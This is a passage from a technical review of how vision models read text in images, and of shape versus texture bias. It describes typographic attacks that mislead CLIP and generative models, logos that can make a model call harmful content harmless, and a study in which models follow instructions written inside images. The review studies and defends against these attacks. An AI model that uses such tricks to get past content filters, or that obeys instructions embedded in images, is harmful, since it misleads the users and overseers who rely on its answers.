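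Image resolution has a large effect on how well even the strongest encoders read text. In Fan and colleagues' tests, increasing the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels raised the reading score of a SigLIP 2 encoder from 42.1 to 58.4. Increasing it from 224 to 518 pixels raised the score of the largest caption-free encoder from 39.4 to 55.1. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that a variant that preserves the image's proportions beats the standard square version on most of its retrieval tests, which include documents and screenshots.

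By 2026, generative vision-language models could read clearly printed text almost perfectly, but they still missed much about how it looked. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 such models whether text was regular, bold, italic or both bold and italic. The best model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL did no better on questions about font, size, style and colour. The model averaged 51.2% with 7 billion parameters, 47.5% with 32 billion and 51.1% with 72 billion. Most of those parameters are in the language model, so this isn't a clean test of larger encoders. But captions seldom mention italics, so the result fits the other evidence that models learn the aspects of text that their training rewards.

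### Removing text from the training data

If learning to read text makes an image encoder worse at recognising objects, removing text from the training images should improve object recognition. Cao and colleagues tested this on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs by either discarding the 40% of images that contained text or blurring the text, while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

| Training pairs | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 |
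|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 76.0% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 75.1% |
| The 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 76.3% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | Not tested |

Discarding images with text raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.1 points but the larger one's by only 0.3. The larger model may have gained less partly because it makes better use of the extra data that filtering removes. Its gain was 1.2 points when compared with training on a random dataset of the same size as the filtered one. Perhaps it also has enough capacity to learn both reading and visual recognition.

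Blurring didn't help, probably because a blurred book cover keeps its old caption, which no longer matches anything in the picture. An experiment by Maini and colleagues supports this explanation. They added different kinds of image-caption pairs to a small training set and measured accuracy on ten object classes. Pairs in which only the text matched the caption hurt accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption. Pairs in which both the object and the text matched the caption were as useful as pairs without text.

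Discarding every image with text therefore wastes good examples. Maini and colleagues' method, T-MARS, covers the text, measures how well the rest of the image matches the caption, and discards the half of the pairs that match worst. The model then trains on the remaining images with their text intact. For ViT-B/32, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points with a pool of 16 million pairs, 3.8 with 32 million and 5.4 with 64 million. In the hand-sorted sample, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 images in which only the text matched the caption, but it also wrongly removed 50 of the 96 in which both the object and the text matched.

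Neither study measured how much reading ability the filtered models lost, though Cao and colleagues expected a loss. The best estimate comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that TextCaps retrieval fell from 56.3% to 31.8% when they left out images with text. They also trained a CLIP model on 107 million text-free LAION pairs. That model reached 52.6% on ImageNet, and its similarity between rendered words and their text was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model.

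### When reading becomes a spurious dependency

Lin and colleagues call CLIP's reading of text in images a bias, and Cao and colleagues would leave reading to a separate text-recognition program. Both views make sense if the only goal is to recognise objects, but people also use these encoders to search for documents, road signs and products, where the writing may be what they are looking for. The word "STOP", for example, is part of what identifies a stop sign. A separate program could transcribe the word, but the system would still have to connect it to the scene.

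Whether writing in an image, such as a label or the company name on the side of a truck, is a spurious cue depends on the task. Reading a label is a good way to identify a brand, but relying on it is spurious when the word determines the answer to a question about the object itself.

Higher scores on reading tests are not evidence that an encoder has become more biased, and they do not show that it can ignore irrelevant text. To measure that ability, a test must keep the object fixed and change only the writing.

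## When written words override the pictured object

Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a misleading label could override the pictured object in CLIP's answers, and researchers have since extended such typographic attacks to generative models and physical scenes, as *QuISE* (2026) recounts. Scale could make this spurious dependency worse, because larger CLIP models tend to read better and so may be more easily misled by written words. The largest test with real photographs found no link between a contrastive model's size and its accuracy under attack, but the models in that test also differ in patch size, training data and training length, each of which seems to affect the result.

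### A test with handwritten notes

In *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues present 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. Nine people took the pictures with different phones, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a synthetic copy by putting the word back in a printed font, so only the writing differs between the copies.

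For each photograph, a model chooses between the object's name and the word on the note. Random guessing would score 50%, and a score below 50% means the model picks the written word more often than the object's name.

Across 99 contrastive models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and the printed words by 36. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images fell from 99.22% to 33.85%, so the model labeled two thirds of the photographs with the written word. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. The test is fairly easy because the words are unrelated to the objects. Cao and colleagues built a test that is probably harder, in which every ImageNet picture carries the name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the correct one.

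Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's number of parameters and its accuracy on the photographs with notes. Their 99 models include 13 trained on data from the two smallest DataComp pools, which contain 13 million and 128 million image-text pairs. None of these 13 lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy when the notes were added, and most did slightly better. They probably can't read the notes, and their small losses are hardly evidence of robustness, since six of them scored only 73% to 76% even on the clean photographs. The other 86 models lost about 30 points on average.

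### Model size and patch size

Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy with the notes is 74.68% for ViT-B/32, 69.16% for ViT-B/16, 62.53% for ViT-L/14, 62.96% for ViT-H/14, 61.93% for ViT-g/14 and 70.89% for ViT-bigG/14. The larger models mostly do worse, but their size may not be the reason. The patches also shrink from 32 to 14 pixels between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which makes small letters easier to read.

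ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of parameters, so comparing them isolates patch size better. These are their accuracies with the notes, from the full results of Westerhoff and colleagues:

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400M | 60.81% | 39.71% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.00% | 58.66% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.93% | 60.81% |
| DataComp, extra-large pool | 79.33% | 68.39% |
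| LAION-2B | 74.68% | 69.16% |
| LAION-400M | 63.48% | 68.91% |

The model with smaller patches does worse on five of the six datasets and is 11.6 points less accurate on average. Wider images also give the encoder more detail, but their effect is less consistent. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 40.14% to 33.85% when the image width rose from 224 to 336 pixels, while SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.40% to 85.70% between 224 and 512 pixels.

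To isolate model size, we can compare models that all use 14-pixel patches:

| Training data and method | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 62.53% | 62.96% | 70.89% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 63.14% | 62.27% | 68.04% |
| CLIPA, DataComp, 224 pixels | 72.61% | 64.69% | 68.04% |
| CLIPA, DataComp, 336 pixels | 74.76% | 61.15% | 64.00% |

From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rises by 5 to 8 points in two of the series and falls by 5 to 11 points in the other two. Size therefore has no consistent effect, and a benefit of size hidden by smaller patches does not fully explain the missing correlation.

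Training length may matter as much as size. Westerhoff and colleagues tested two ViT-g/14 models trained on LAION-2B. The one trained for 12 billion samples scored 69.25%, and the one trained for 34 billion, in larger batches, scored 61.93%. With 1,162 photographs, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so chance in which photographs were chosen can't easily explain the 7-point gap.

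A similar pattern appears in tests with many possible answers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, measured how often five models trained on LAION-2B gave the written word as their answer. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words, the rate rose with model size from 30.8% for ViT-B/16 to 39.0% for L/14, 42.0% for H/14 and 45.8% for g/14, but fell to 32.5% for bigG/14, the largest model.

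They also built a test from 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using an image-editing model to add words as neon signs, billboards, speech balloons and other realistic text. The rates on this test ranged from 31.0% to 36.9%, again with no steady trend, and the largest model had the lowest rate.

### Training data and filtering

Training data makes a larger difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on ten datasets by OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP. The number of training samples comes from the names of the released models.

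| Training data | Samples seen | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Large pool, captions that match ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 91.82% |
| Large pool, images that resemble ImageNet classes | 1 billion | 90.96% |
| Large pool, basic filter | 1 billion | 90.09% |
| Large pool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.72% |
| Large pool, DataComp filter | 1 billion | 80.10% |
| Large pool, LAION's filter | 1 billion | 79.24% |
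| Large pool, filtered by CLIP score | 1 billion | 71.15% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.16% |
| LAION-400M | about 13 billion | 69.04% |
| Extra-large pool, DataComp filter | 13 billion | 68.39% |

The first seven models share an architecture, a pool of candidate pairs and a training length. Filtering alone changes their accuracy by over 20 points. Keeping only the pairs whose image and caption OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores as most similar lowers accuracy by 17.6 points compared with no filter. The researchers suggest that the filter passes ViT-L/14's weakness on to the new models. This is plausible because such filters favour pictures whose printed words repeat the caption.

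The same drop in accuracy appears at a larger scale. Among ViT-L/14 models trained for 13 billion samples on the extra-large pool, the one trained on unfiltered data scored 74.68% with the notes, while the one trained on data filtered by CLIP score reached 57.62%, 17.1 points lower. LAION's filter, which lowered accuracy by over 9 points on the large pool, made almost no difference here. So curation that improves ordinary accuracy can make written words more misleading. DataComp's filter, for example, was associated with smaller accuracy drops on unusual animal backgrounds, but the ViT-L/14 trained on its filtered data scores only 60.38% with the notes.

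Moving from the large to the extra-large DataComp pool lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.10% to 68.39%. The change was even greater for ViT-B/32, which lost no accuracy to the notes when trained on the medium pool but lost 19.6 points when trained on the extra-large pool. In both comparisons the encoder stays the same, but training also gets 13 to 100 times longer, so the change can't be due to dataset size alone. It probably reflects models learning to read, since a model has to read a word to use its meaning.

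Beyond that stage, a larger dataset has no consistent effect. ViT-B/16 does equally well with LAION-400M and LAION-2B, while the larger dataset raises accuracy by 11.2 points for ViT-B/32 and lowers it by 4.2 points for ViT-L/14. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three models on both sizes of the MetaCLIP dataset, and all three did 2 to 5 points better with the full set than with 400 million pairs.

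The training method may matter too. On one shared dataset, SigLIP models averaged 75.80% and CLIP vision transformers 69.04%, although each average covers only two models. A multilingual SigLIP model scored 89.66%, against 80.96% for the ordinary version at the same resolution. All the words on the notes are in English, so the multilingual model may have done better because it learned less from English captions.

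### The attention heads that carry words

In a CLIP vision transformer, the summary token that becomes the image vector gathers information through attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the image patches and copies a weighted mixture of their contents into the token. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Dyslexify* that a small number of these heads account for most of the misleading effect of written words.

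They first trained linear classifiers to predict either the object or the added word from the summary token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network.

To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none. They scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention went to the text:

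$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention weight from the summary token to patch $t$ of image $x$ in head $h$. In ViT-B/16 the text covered two of the 14 rows of patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would place about 14% of it on the text. Most heads showed no special focus on the text, but a few in the later layers scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

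The researchers then went through the heads from the highest score down, switching off a head's contribution to the summary token if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. The table shows the effect on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with a wrong class name added, and on a reading test in which the model picks the word shown in a picture from a short list. The reading scores before the change are calculated from the reported scores and drops.

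| Model | Heads switched off | Objects with a wrong word, before and after | Reading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9%, 66.8% | 55.5%, 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9%, 72.2% | 65.8%, 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1%, 75.3% | 63.5%, 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 46.7%, 68.8% | 65.1%, 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9%, 78.6% | 74.8%, 54.5% |

Switching off 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads improved object recognition by 17 to 22 points, but all five models also read worse.

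Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the errors by gradually varying the heads' influence. In these heads, they fixed the summary token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose, the token received less information from the patches and misleading words had less effect. This is much stronger evidence than the finding that some heads attend to text, because a head could attend to text without influencing the answer.

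The researchers also tried a simple alternative, using a text detector to find the words and then blurring them. This worked even better, raising accuracy to between 68.5% and 80.8%. But it takes extra computation for every picture, while switching off heads is a one-time change.

The method also helped with medical images. Adding misleading words to skin images cut the zero-shot accuracy of a dermatology version of CLIP from 84.1% to 62.1% on one melanoma test. Switching off the responsible heads brought it back to 81.4%.

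### Larger models and look-alikes

Larger CLIP models did better on the look-alike test by Dreyer and colleagues, which includes pictures with misleading writing. Such writing remained a weak point, but the evidence is thin because only 21 of the 232 cases involve it. Another 57 involve other spurious correlations, and the rest come from ambiguous words and compound nouns.

The comparison also favours the larger models in two ways. The researchers found the cases by examining ViT-B/16, so they selected mistakes that this model makes. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on DataComp, so some of its advantage could come from the data.

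For spurious correlations involving written words, prompts with sentence templates and fuller class descriptions raised the probability of ranking a true member of the class above a look-alike by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a short word in a picture closely matches a prompt that contains little else, and that a longer prompt weakens the match. The same changes made no difference to the other spurious correlations.

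### Generative models

Generative vision-language models can compare what they see with the user's question before answering, so their errors needn't mirror those of their image encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues gave such models the same choice between object and word:

| Model | Clean photographs | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
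| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

The three LLaVA models use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored only 33.85% by itself. The difference between them must come from the language model or the training that joins it to the encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models resist misleading words better. But the 13B LLaVA model does no better than the 7B one, and Gemma 3 gets worse before it gets better as it grows. The 34B LLaVA model also seems to use a different family of language model from the 13B one, so size may not be the only cause. The 90B Llama model does worse than both the 34B LLaVA and the 27B Gemma model.

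A more robust encoder didn't help in the one direct test. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with a CLIPA encoder that had scored 74.76% with the notes, more than twice the original encoder's score. The new LLaVA scored 45.48%, compared with 54.69% for the original LLaVA, and was also less accurate on clean photographs. They tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training settings, so the result is preliminary.

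One likely reason is that LLaVA passes the encoder's patch tokens to the language model, not only a single summary vector. The written word can reach the language model through these tokens even if it has little effect on CLIP's own classification. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they switched off text-related heads in the encoders of newer generative models. Average accuracy under attack rose by at most 1.7 points, while a similar change in CLIP itself often brought gains of 10 to 30 points.

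Those newer models do not consistently improve with size either. On questions that require ignoring misleading text, Qwen3-VL scored 63.0% with 4 billion parameters, 70.1% with 8 billion and 65.0% with 30 billion, although the largest version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. InternVL3.5 fell from 58.2% at 8 billion to 53.1% at 14 billion, while Gemma 3 rose from 44.4% at 4 billion to 48.2% at 12 billion. Without corresponding scores on clean images, resistance to misleading text cannot be separated from general ability to answer the questions.

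All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost under 3 points on the sticky-note test, so newer models had little room to improve. Misleading text may still matter in harder settings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies how misleading physical stickers affect household robots, where picking the wrong object has practical consequences.

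### Watermarks and logos

A watermark can also mislead a model without naming the wrong answer. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually near the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, an older image classifier, uses this watermark as evidence for "carton". Li and colleagues, who also created the UrbanCars test, used this finding to build ImageNet-W, which adds such a watermark to ordinary ImageNet pictures. According to *SLANT* (2024), models ranging from ResNet-50 to CLIP rely on the watermark as a cue for cartons.

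The dependency on watermarks isn't limited to classifiers trained on ImageNet. But ResNet-50 and CLIP differ in training data and method as well as size, so comparing them doesn't show whether scale strengthens or weakens the dependency. The mechanism also differs from that of a typographic attack. The word "taxi" can mislead CLIP about a clock even if the two never appeared together in its training data, while a watermark has to appear often enough with a class for the model to associate them.

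*SLANT* presents a partly automatic way to find logos that affect a model's answers. It reports that seemingly harmless logos can lead foundation models to describe people with negative adjectives or classify harmful content as harmless. A content filter that is sensitive to logos could therefore fail even if nobody had added misleading text.

### Reading a word without choosing it

In all five models that Hufe and colleagues examined, a linear classifier could identify the added word from the final summary token with over 99% accuracy. The added words lowered object recognition by 37 points in ViT-g but by 23 in ViT-bigG, which read the words best of the five. A model has to read a word before the word's meaning can cause an error, but among models that can read, better reading doesn't necessarily bring more errors.

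The LLaVA models show the same pattern. From the 13B to the 34B version, accuracy on a standard test of reading text in photographs rose only from 66.9% to 69.3%, while accuracy with the sticky notes rose by almost 27 points. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found the opposite relationship in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. Across five older models, those that read better were more likely to follow written instructions in an image, with a correlation of 0.861. But following an instruction takes more than reading it, and five models are too few to separate the effect of reading ability from that of general ability.

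A model can also learn to treat text differently depending on the task. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that receives a written instruction with the picture. The instruction determines whether the output represents the object or the word printed over it, and an instruction to ignore text made the encoder more robust to misleading labels. An ordinary CLIP encoder takes no instruction, so it computes the same image vector whether the user wants to identify the object or find the word. Any separation has to happen afterwards, in the prompt or in the model that uses the vector.

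## Shape, texture and human-like errors

A model's answer can depend on an object's texture instead of its shape, just as it can depend on a word written in the picture. When a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, people nearly always answer "cat", while most classifiers trained on ImageNet answer "elephant". Some models trained on larger datasets choose the shape more often, as people do. But blurring the pictures has a similar effect without any retraining, so a preference for shape is weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on spurious features.

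### The cue-conflict test

Robert Geirhos and five colleagues introduced the standard test in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. In 80 of them the shape and texture come from the same category, so researchers leave these out. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, write the measure as

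$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}$$

where $S$ is the share of images for which the model names the shape's category and $T$ is the share for which it names the texture's. People average 96%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores about 21%.

Shape bias counts only answers that name the shape or texture category, so it does not measure accuracy. A model with $S=57\%$ and $T=38\%$ has a shape bias of 60%, and so does a model with $S=6\%$ and $T=4\%$, which names neither category for 90% of pictures.

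The choice of prompts also affects measured shape bias. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one prompt per class and 57% with 80 prompts. But using 80 prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on a wider set of altered pictures from 55% to 71%.

### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to detect this. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and unrelated errors, their expected agreement is

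$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is the observed agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 have an expected agreement of $0.72+0.02=0.74$. If they agree on 80% of the pictures, $\kappa=0.06/0.26$, or about 0.23. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

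Unequal accuracies limit how high $\kappa$ can be. The two observers in this example can agree on at most 90% of the pictures, so their $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.62. An observer who is always right has a $\kappa$ of zero with anyone who makes mistakes.

The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, error consistency between networks and people was close to zero. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other.

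### Large training sets and the gap with people

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures. This comparison became the model-vs-human benchmark. Five sets are sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures restyled as paintings. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, blur or rotation. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory, where each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.

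The table shows averages over the 17 sets. The human averages come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
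| ViT-L | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

CLIP closes over 90% of the accuracy gap between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and people, but only about a third of the gap in error consistency. Noisy Student, a large network trained partly on labels that other networks produced, is far more accurate than people, but its errors are less human-like than those of the ResNet-50. None of the 52 models matched the human shape bias, though vision transformers and several models trained on more data came closer than standard convolutional networks.

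The errors became more human-like mainly on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. More accurate models also had higher error consistency with humans on these sets, but not on the other twelve.

### Data, architecture and objective

Geirhos and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of training data, architecture and training method. Training on more than ImageNet had the clearest effect on both accuracy and error consistency. Transformers had a small advantage in error consistency, while image-only methods such as SimCLR had no clear overall effect. The SimCLR models handled some distortions unusually well, but so did ordinary classifiers trained with the same image alterations.

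The regression treats every dataset larger than ImageNet as "large", so it can't show whether further growth helps. The results in the table suggest it may not. Among the three ResNet-50 models, error consistency is highest with 14 million images, not 940 million. For ViT-L, it is slightly lower with 14 million images than with ImageNet alone. These comparisons are rough because the models also differ in training method.

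The BiT-M family allows a cleaner comparison of model size because it includes three pairs of networks with the same depth and 14 million training images but different widths. In all three pairs, the wider network has lower error consistency, by 0.010 to 0.048.

CLIP's high score is harder to explain. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that data volume was the reason, since Noisy Student had seen a comparable number of images. To test whether better labels had helped, they relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers, but a ResNet-50 trained on those labels was no more robust. CLIP's loss wasn't enough on its own either, because the ResNet-50 version of CLIP did very poorly on most of the distortions. They concluded that the loss and the transformer architecture work together. The distribution of CLIP's training data largely explains its robustness on the ImageNet shift test sets, but these results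 show that such robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to noise or rotation.

Training data may still explain why models resemble each other. On restyled pictures, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.56. Two ResNet-50s, one of them trained on a restyled version of ImageNet, had only 0.09. On silhouettes the two pairs differed little, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. Consistent with this, *Spuriosity Rankings* found that 89 models did poorly on the same classes.

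### ViT-22B and larger CLIP models

Google's ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 billion labelled images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded at the time according to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023). A ViT-L trained on 14 million images scores 42%. The two models differ greatly in both size and training data, so the difference in shape bias can't be attributed to either alone.

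Error consistency has barely changed. It is 0.26 for the same version of ViT-22B. Wolff and colleagues measured 0.28 for both a CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's much smaller ViT-B/32, although the larger model is more accurate (78% against 71%).

Rising accuracy explains part of this stagnation, because models more accurate than people have to disagree with them on some pictures. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy, and that the ceiling falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. But current models are well below the ceiling, so it doesn't explain most of the gap.

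### Generative classifiers and blurred pictures

Image generators came closer to people than any of these models. To classify with one, Jaini and colleagues add noise to a picture and let the generator remove it again, once for each class, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". The answer is the class whose reconstructions come closest to the original:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\|x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\|^2\right]$$

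Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is its noisy version at noise level $t$, $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction for class $y$, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, and $w_t$ is the weight on noise level $t$. This method works for Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Parti, which generates a picture piece by piece, can calculate a picture's probability directly.

| Classifier | Image width in pixels | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
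|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 384 | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 224 | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 224 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, blurred pictures | 224 | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| People | | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

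Jaini and colleagues suspected that training on noisy images teaches a generator to ignore fine texture, so they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise. When they also added the noise at test time, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. With the noise only in training, shape bias was 57% and error consistency rose slightly, to 0.24.

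Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen classifies pictures that are only 64 pixels wide, and shrinking a picture to that size removes fine detail, including much of its texture. This is a form of low-pass filtering, which keeps gradual changes across a picture and discards rapid ones. Shrinking the pictures given to CLIP, without changing its encoder, raised its error consistency above Imagen's, and blurring them raised it further. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with blurred pictures, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise.

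The researchers chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself, which favours their result. But they also tried a filter based on measurements of how well people see fine and coarse patterns at short exposures, and it did almost as well, with an error consistency of 0.365. People who see a picture for 200 milliseconds don't take in all its detail, so the unblurred comparison had given the models more information than people had.

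Low resolution can't explain all of the generators' preference for shape, however. Stable Diffusion and Parti used much larger pictures and still had a shape bias above 90%. Both compress the picture first, which may also discard texture, but Wolff and colleagues didn't test this. Neither had a higher error consistency than unblurred CLIP, so the evidence that generators are better models of human errors came mainly from Imagen.

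Blurring images helped CLIP models with 14-pixel patches more than those with 32-pixel patches. Wolff and colleagues suggest that small patches lead a model to use fine texture. The larger public CLIP models usually have smaller patches, so this effect could hide a benefit of model size.

### Changing the answer with a prompt

Generative vision-language models can answer questions about either shape or texture in the same image. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024 with multiple-choice questions about the cue-conflict images. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, and most scored higher than CLIP's ViT-L/14 (roughly 60%), which many of them use as their image encoder.

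Asking vision-language models for the texture or the shape shifted their answers, but never close to all texture or all shape. Prompts found by another language model moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. Prompts were better at steering answers toward texture than toward shape. Instructions affect people similarly, and their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when experimenters told them to ignore shape.

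The encoder's output must therefore contain both cues, and later processing helps determine which one the answer is based on. Gavrikov and colleagues found no evidence that a language model with 34 billion parameters responded more to such prompts than one with 13 billion.

### Resisting texture without recognising whole shapes

The cue-conflict images may exaggerate how much models prefer texture, because the texture covers the background as well as the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually replaced the background with white and checked whether a model's vector for each picture was closer to that of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the share of shape matches rose from 2% to slightly over half. CLIP's ViT-B/16 went from a strong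 preference for texture to 70–80% shape matches. But untrained networks also preferred shape on a white background, so this test doesn't show that a model recognises objects by their shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the textures contain pieces of outline and colour, and that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, and to reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

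| Observer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But their comparison is uneven, because by their own measurements smoothing a picture leaves about half of its texture, while cutting it into 36 pieces and shuffling them leaves less than a fifth of its shape. The effect of training is clearer, because the two ResNet-50s have the same number of parameters. CLIP's results are the closest to people's, but it differs from the plain ViT in both data and objective.

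*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use whole-object shape. It uses an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both objects, and because both images contain the same pieces, it has to use their arrangement. BagNets, which process only small areas of an image at a time, scored between 1% and 6%.

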